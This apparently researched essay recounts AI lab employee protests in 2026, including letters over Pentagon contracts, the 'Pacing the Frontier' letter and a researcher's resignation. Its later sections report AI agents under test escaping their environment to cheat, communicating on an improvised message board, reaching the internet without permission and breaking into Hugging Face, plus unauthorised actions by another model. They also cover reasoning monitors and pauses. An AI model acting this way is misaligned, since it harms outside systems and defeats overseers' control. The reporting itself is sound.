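By 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The signatories thought the Pentagon, which was negotiating with both companies, was exploiting each one's "fear that the other will give in" (quoted in HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). They reasoned that this would work only if people at each company didn't know where the others stood. They hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

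The letter was an attempt to solve a coordination problem. If one company refused alone, it would lose the contract to a rival and change nothing, but if all of them refused, the Pentagon would have much worse options. However, knowing that a rival's employees wanted to refuse didn't assure anyone that its chief executive, who had to make the decision, would do so. The signatories also did not threaten to resign or stop work.

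By 28 February the letter had 573 signatures from Google employees and 93 from OpenAI employees, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The organisers checked that signatories were current employees but let them hide their names from the public. About half had done so when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported just over 450 signatures.

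Most of the signatories were from Google, but OpenAI's staff were more likely to sign. Google's 573 signatories were 0.3% of its parent company's roughly 190,000 employees, while OpenAI's 93 were about 2% of its staff of roughly 4,000, on Olson's figures. Altman had much less to fear from the 2026 letter than OpenAI's board had in November 2023, when 97% of staff signed a letter demanding his return and warning that they might leave.

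More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, but the chief scientist doesn't decide which contracts Google signs.

### OpenAI's contract

Altman said publicly on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but he proposed to enforce them differently, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI wanted to keep improving its monitoring as it learned how the military used its models, and to have researchers with security clearances track that use. It also wanted to run the models only in the cloud, which would keep them off devices such as autonomous weapons.

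OpenAI's arrangement could have been stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and it could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor block it. If OpenAI got its monitoring and cleared staff, it would have some chance of noticing a violation. But if OpenAI's contract allowed any lawful use, as Hegseth's January order required, the company might have no right to object to lawful surveillance, even if it noticed it.

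OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. According to the news site Hvylya, The Atlantic reported that Altman was already negotiating the deal when he spoke in support of the limits. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI and so was not a neutral judge, told his staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater".

Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics since late 2024, publicly quit in protest at the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. No wave of resignations followed, and OpenAI kept the contract.

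Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's penalties would discourage experts from openly debating the technology's dangers. OpenAI and Google staff filed another in the Washington case. Lin cited the San Francisco brief in her ruling, but only on whether the penalties would deter people from speaking, which the government had not disputed. She would probably have ruled the same way without it.

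### Google's classified contract

Google took two months longer to decide. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, which went well beyond the two limits in the February letter. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not enforce any limits it negotiated, because it could not monitor how its AI was used on classified networks cut off from the internet. They also wrote that people who build AI know that these systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

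The deal became public the next day. It let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract. The letter had little chance of changing the result because the negotiations were already nearly finished.

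Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain who had signed the letter, said management had mainly responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust it to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said, in remarks The Next Web quoted from Bloomberg. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

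DeepMind's British staff then tried to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Managers could not simply close a union the way Google had closed its mailing lists. But where British law makes an employer bargain with a union, it covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognise a union and still refuse to discuss its military customers.

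### Opposition to military use and fear of catastrophe

Not all of these protesters were safety-concerned, if that means fearing a catastrophe from advanced AI. The Maven protesters in 2018 objected to helping an army find people to kill, and that objection didn't depend on AI becoming more capable. A pacifist may oppose military AI but dismiss human extinction as science fiction, while someone who fears extinction may want democracies to have the best military AI because a dictatorship might otherwise get it first. Amodei holds roughly the latter view.

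Objections to military uses of AI overlap with concerns about catastrophic risk on autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. Liguori worried about AI agents because they can act so independently, and compared the contract to handing over a powerful tool while giving up control of how people use it. Alignment researchers have a similar fear about systems far more capable than today's. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that governments could use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to create "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Many people who study catastrophic risk would count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe.

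The signatories' jobs also suggest that they were a mixed group. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 people in technical safety. Even if the true number was twice that, they could make up only about a tenth of the Google employees who had signed by 28 February. Kalinowski built hardware. The letters are therefore better evidence of how much employees can influence a lab by speaking up than of what happens when a lab employs people who fear catastrophe.

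### Why Anthropic held out

Leaders' own beliefs explain Anthropic's refusal better than staff pressure does. The two limits had been in its military terms from the start, and Amodei did much of the negotiating himself. Beliefs explain OpenAI's decision less well, since Altman said he supported the same limits but signed the contract anyway. He may have thought his safeguards would work, or cared more about the contract than the limits. At Google, Hassabis had publicly argued for national security work a year before the dispute.

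Dependence on government business does not explain why Anthropic held out when OpenAI and Google did not, because Anthropic had more immediate business to lose. Its technology was deeply embedded in the Pentagon's classified systems, and Hegseth had told its leaders what would happen if they refused. Fear of punishment may still have influenced the other two companies. When Google dropped Maven in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers, but by April 2026 Google's executives had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor in the country.

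The Pentagon was also able to replace Anthropic. By September 2026, Michael said that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, including everything on Palantir's Maven system (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He claimed that soldiers on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had a strong motive to say so after leading the dispute, but the speed of the move is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's refusal disrupted the Pentagon for months but did not deprive it of frontier AI.

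Individual employees were easier to bypass than in 2018. The Pentagon wanted access to general-purpose models that OpenAI and Google had already built for other customers. Some engineers still had to install the models on classified networks, but the companies didn't need the consent of the researchers who had trained them. A researcher could refuse military work and keep improving Gemini, and the Pentagon would still get the improvements.

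### What staff changed at each company

In 2018, Google staff asked the company to end Maven and ban war technology. They used a mass petition, resignations and refusals to work, and won the first demand and part of the second. Executives had hoped that Maven would lead to bigger contracts, so Google would probably have renewed it without the protest. In 2026, staff wanted Google to refuse classified work, but their only leverage was a petition and the embarrassment they could cause. Google signed a contract for classified work, and it almost certainly would have done the same if staff had not written to Pichai.

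OpenAI's staff wanted Altman to keep to Anthropic's two limits. They relied mainly on the joint letter, which contained no threat, and Kalinowski resigned only after the company had made its deal. Altman publicly endorsed the limits a day after the letter appeared, so employees may have influenced what he said and perhaps which safeguards he requested. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look responsible while it took over a rival's work, and staff did not stop it from signing the deal.

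Anthropic's employees didn't need a public campaign because their leaders were already refusing to give up the limits. Amodei would probably have refused even with a different workforce. Still, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its employees had joined because of that purpose. If Amodei had wanted to give in, he would have had to consider how many of them might leave.

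## The 2026 staff letter on slowing AI, and a resignation

The employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman in early 2026 wanted their companies to turn down business. In July, more than a thousand lab employees wrote to the US government about the speed of AI development, and some of their leaders signed too. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". By the end of that week, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Some of their leaders had been moving toward that position for months, so it is unclear how much the staff influenced the labs.

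### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any lab to slow down then. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause but did want to be able to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

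"Automated AI development" means AI models doing the research that produces their successors. If each generation can build the next faster than people could, a process known as recursive self-improvement, models' abilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need more time. But they said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

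The signatories didn't say what those tools should be. At a minimum, each lab would need a way to check that its rivals were keeping to an agreement. Nolan explained that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed arrangements that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Competition law is another obstacle, because it may prohibit companies from agreeing among themselves to hold back a product. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, raised this problem in his comment on the letter.

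The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident gave people a new reason to sign, so the number of signatures reflects alarm in late July 2026 as well as longer-held beliefs.

### Who signed

A GitHub user, akrolsmir, saved the public list of signatories on the day of publication. This copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere, such as the start-up Thinking Machines. By early August the total had reached 1,324, a figure Willison quoted on his blog. The "right to warn" letter two years earlier had 13 signatories.

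Many signatories did capability work. They include Nick Joseph, who was in charge of training Claude when he defended Anthropic's safety policy in 2024, and several people who worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, at OpenAI. A recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic also signed, as did Joe Carlsmith and Jan Leike.

Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) hid their names from the public, compared with about half of the early signatories of February's letter on military AI. People evidently felt safer signing this one publicly, probably because so many of their superiors had.

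On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Names on the saved list | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
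| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 199 (all of Google) | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares depend heavily on the LinkedIn figures. Press reports in March put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500. If that was still right in July, OpenAI's 350 signatories were 7.8% of the company, not 3.3%. OpenAI was hiring quickly, so the true share is probably in between. LinkedIn also seems to overcount. It listed 5,567 people at Anthropic in July, but the company reported about 5,300 in a filing for the end of September, after two more months of growth.

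With the 3.3% figure, OpenAI's employees were only a third as likely to sign the letter as Anthropic's, which fits the common view that Anthropic's staff worry much more, but the difference is modest with the 7.8% figure. The 1.9% figure for Google DeepMind has a different flaw. Trask seems to have compared signatures from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, with the staff of DeepMind alone, so the true share must be somewhat lower.

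Google's total is also small compared with the 573 employees who had signed the February letter on military uses by the end of that month. At OpenAI, more people signed in July (330) than in February (93). Some people signed both kinds of protest, including Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who criticised Google's classified contract. But the totals support the view that opposition to military AI and fear of losing control of AI are largely separate causes with different supporters.

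### Whether it was pressure from below

The letter had the support of lab leaders from the start, unlike most staff petitions, which ask leaders for something. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his cofounders signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. The day after it appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

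Anthropic had also made much the same request before the letter, calling on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Axios described the company as the first frontier lab to do so explicitly. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore supporting company policy. Mowshowitz noticed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known names at the labs had signed.

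Meta is the exception. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's 62 signatories were publicly disagreeing with the man who controls their company, and they were the smallest group among the four big companies. This suggests that the list would have been much shorter if Altman and Amodei had shared Zuckerberg's view.

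Because the leaders supported the letter, it drew an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to Amodei, although the letter says that a company stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. It is less fair to ordinary engineers, who can't stop the company by stopping work themselves. Other critics suspected the big labs of lobbying for rules that would keep competitors out. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

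A letter that management supports can still influence a government. One reader of Mowshowitz's article doubted this, arguing that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the 2023 letter to OpenAI's board did. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who had helped build nuclear weapons but had little political influence when they opposed them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal makes it politically easier for them to act.

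The letter may also have helped the labs coordinate. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it would establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that people at each lab know about the danger and know that people at the other labs know too. February's signatories had hoped for something similar but could only show one another what their colleagues thought. In July, leaders could see the names of their counterparts at rival labs.

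### A deliberately mild text

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too timid. Mowshowitz reprinted his clause-by-clause criticism with replies.

Soares objected to the letter's opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement that began by praising the better commutes the bridge might bring would impress nobody.

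He also thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers would take it to mean fixing models that sometimes break out of tests, while signatories could privately take it to mean preventing machines from replacing humanity. He saw little use in "security measures" against an AI that was already improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

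Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Soares's version of that sentence, but he supported the organisers' choice because the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He thought the ambiguity was intentional and right. He also thought "pace" was a strong choice because it avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". He defended the mention of security measures because they are necessary, even if they aren't enough.

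The signatories' comments suggest that Mowshowitz was right about the trade-off. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy signed despite opposing any stop, and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many artificial superintelligences. It is unlikely that both would have signed Soares's text. But because the letter appealed to people with such different views, it is a poor count of safety-concerned staff. Some people who signed it may not expect a catastrophe, and some who do expect one may have found it too weak or never seen it.

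### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and was leaving the industry after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His work was on making models more capable rather than safer. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously.

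"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his view, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called it a "hubristic gamble" for a private company to decide to enter the last stage of that race.

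Coxon went further than the letter he had signed. He thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on a pace, but he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race. He thought preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because AI was coming anyway, or call for different conditions.

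He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had not been promoting that company either.

His short stay limits what he could know about Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes amounted to "excessive paranoia", which made it easier to justify pressing on. His resignation is evidence of how Anthropic's staff think about the race rather than of any particular failure.

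### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day, senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger began his reply with "Jacob is correct here", estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

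All three remained at Anthropic. They agreed with Coxon about the danger, but Hubinger, at least, disagreed with his verdict on the company because he believed Anthropic was trying its best. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to stay, because that also depends on what they think their employer would do without them.

Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak, whereas Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain. Hubinger and Marks might have said the same things at another time, but Coxon gave them a public claim to confirm, and as current employees they were harder to dismiss as disgruntled. Axios said Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

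Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 had about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The three said similar things, and Leike was much more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to a change in public opinion, largely because Americans had turned against data centres and the electricity they use. He also cited research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The attention did bring in politicians, and within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

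### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Within nine hours that day, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

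Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

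He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. He thought current models were capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had. He was not asking companies to stop training.

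Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

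The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* presented the chief executives' calls as following his resignation. But other pressures came first. In July, Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the legislators behind three state AI laws, described the summer's incidents as a warning shot. By 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He added, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

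The companies also had commercial interests in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. That doesn't explain why Musk, whose models were further behind, welcomed the plan, but agreeing in principle did not commit him to anything. Karpf accepted much of what Amodei wrote about the dangers of competition, and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself.

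### What the government and Anthropic did next

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which makes the name misleading. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House planned to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027.

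The accord is remarkable for an administration that had dismissed calls for regulation, but it isn't what the staff had requested, because auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules but can't make several companies slow down together. The government came closer to the letter's request when it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentioned in a footnote to his next essay. Sharing reports of accidents may help countries agree on more later, but a hotline doesn't let them check how fast anyone is training.

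In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He therefore rejected at least a general version of the ban that Coxon thought might become necessary.

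The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, so that people had time to examine the new model first. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

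A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a close race, and it goes beyond anything the July letter asked of the labs. The 14-day wait is much less demanding, at under a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted for everyone. Investors weren't alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They may have expected the law to restrain its rivals too, or thought the delay was too short to matter.

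Congress would have to pass any such law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats would control both houses from January 2027 and had joined the calls for a bill. The White House might still resist. China, whose cooperation the letter's signatories needed, had dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

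Meanwhile the labs kept building new models. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. It told reporters this on the day Coxon resigned, at a briefing about a mathematical breakthrough. OpenAI had paused some training over the summer after the break-in, but it evidently didn't see its support for the letter as a reason to hold back a larger model. The signatories had asked only for the means to slow down later, which made the letter easy for the companies to endorse and meant that OpenAI broke no promise by starting the training.

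### What the letter and the resignation changed

The signatories had said on record that they wanted government support for tools to slow AI development. Four months later, they had an accord about auditors, a hotline and a proposal for a law. Coxon wanted more, including a possible ban on improving models, but no large lab or government had adopted such a ban.

The signatories relied mostly on their reputations, and none of them threatened in the letter to resign or refuse work. Amodei's November essay suggests that they had a stronger option. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. If he is right, 350 OpenAI employees who said they would leave unless the company slowed down could have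 had far more effect than 350 who agreed with its official position. Coxon gave up his shares, but Anthropic could easily replace one researcher who had been there for four months, so he relied on publicity.

Anthropic changed its conduct more than the other companies did, by admitting outside evaluators and delaying a model. It would probably have done something similar without the letter. Its leaders had asked for coordination in June, and both of Amodei's reasons for going further in September concerned what AI systems were doing. The staff's contribution is easier to see in how the labs' leaders acted together. Amodei took his essay's title and stated goal from the letter, and its signatories gave him good reason to expect support from the other labs. Without Coxon, he would probably still have published the essay, but perhaps some weeks later and to far less attention.

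## OpenAI in 2026: a training pause, three dismissals and outside assessors

When about 350 OpenAI employees signed the July letter, the company was dealing with an emergency because its own models had attacked another business. Over the next four months OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, dismissed three safety researchers and agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work. Executives have most reason to listen to safety staff just after a serious accident. But an accident also gives executives their own reasons to be careful, so a cautious response doesn't prove that staff brought it about.

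### Before the break-in

OpenAI disbanded another safety team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. It had formed the team in September 2024, a few months after dissolving Superalignment. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a hostile commentary, says the team had seven members, whom the company moved to other posts. OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganization". The commentary describes a habit of setting up safety teams to demonstrate responsibility and then dissolving them when the pressure to release products grows.

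The closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less safety work. The seven people were a small part of its safety staff, if the reports of about 200 are right, and they could continue safety work elsewhere in the company. But the closure removed a group whose leader could speak for it, and this was at least the third such group to close in two years, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

In early July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. Several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. OpenAI announced the executive's departure before it knew about the attack, so the executive can't have resigned over it. The departure date fell three days after the company had to tell the public what its models had done.

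### A warning that went nowhere

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The security team fixed the flaws it had found and the tests resumed, but within days the agents had found new ways out.

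OpenAI has said little about what the team did with its observation in May. Its members may have raised the alarm only for managers to ignore them, or they may have treated the observation as a technical oddity and raised no concern. Only in the first case would staff have tried and failed to influence the company. OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs", which is consistent with either possibility.

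The company also had a tool that might have caught the agents. Its researchers had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans. OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. Still, the safety researchers had done useful work in advance, but it didn't help because the company hadn't applied it to some of its most dangerous experiments.

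### The August pause

As soon as OpenAI had traced the attack, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then checked each project before letting it resume. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause covered the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. Many projects involving Astra, then unreleased, also had to wait until they met tougher security standards.

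Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. The pause was limited, since some training of Astra continued under the new standards. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a more powerful model. This didn't necessarily break the hold on the largest run, because a new model normally goes through pretraining before reinforcement learning.

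The pause had a basis in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which, according to Fortune, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, to allow time to devise more safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the break-in, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also said in early August that it was pausing some work because of what Astra could do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

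The dates don't quite fit that explanation. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Researchers may already have had preliminary results, but OpenAI had been restricting its models since July, so the break-in probably started the slowdown and the framework gave the company a further reason to continue it.

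OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had a sound reason: the agents had done their damage during internal testing, and the company wanted rules that covered training as well as release. But revising a rule the first time it has to be applied also gives a lab the chance to weaken it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by the European Union, notes that the Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires, so the promise to pause may depend on the company's willingness to keep it.

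### Who decided

OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, either in its announcement or in its later account of the incident. Some people in the industry credited the staff letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But the first restrictions came before the letter, and its signatories had not asked any company to stop training. The letter may still have encouraged executives to go further, and it evidently influenced how they described their decision, since OpenAI said it was "pacing" development.

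Politicians were also pressing for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. He wrote about a week before OpenAI's announcement, but the company had already slowed down by then. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it was reportedly preparing to go public and another break-in would have frightened investors and customers.

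Executives most likely decided to pause because of the break-in, using what safety and security staff had told them about it and about Astra. There is no sign that staff had to force them. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was publicly calling for mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary slowdowns (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause in February, so it seems to have stopped without a rule like OpenAI's. Both companies paused after their own agents had attacked outside systems, so the accidents explain the pauses better than either company's safety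 framework does.

Anthropic was less open about its pause at first. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and had ended by the time it was disclosed, it had probably begun before that article appeared.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the companies' pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that the world needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

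### New powers and a second pause

The changes in August gave safety staff more formal power. OpenAI introduced a system that monitors models during training and testing and sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An employee on call can do this without first persuading the chief executive. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

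OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it, though that percentage referred to a different total. Managers had been able to put off the team's research on future systems, but after July they needed monitoring to restart their own experiments safely.

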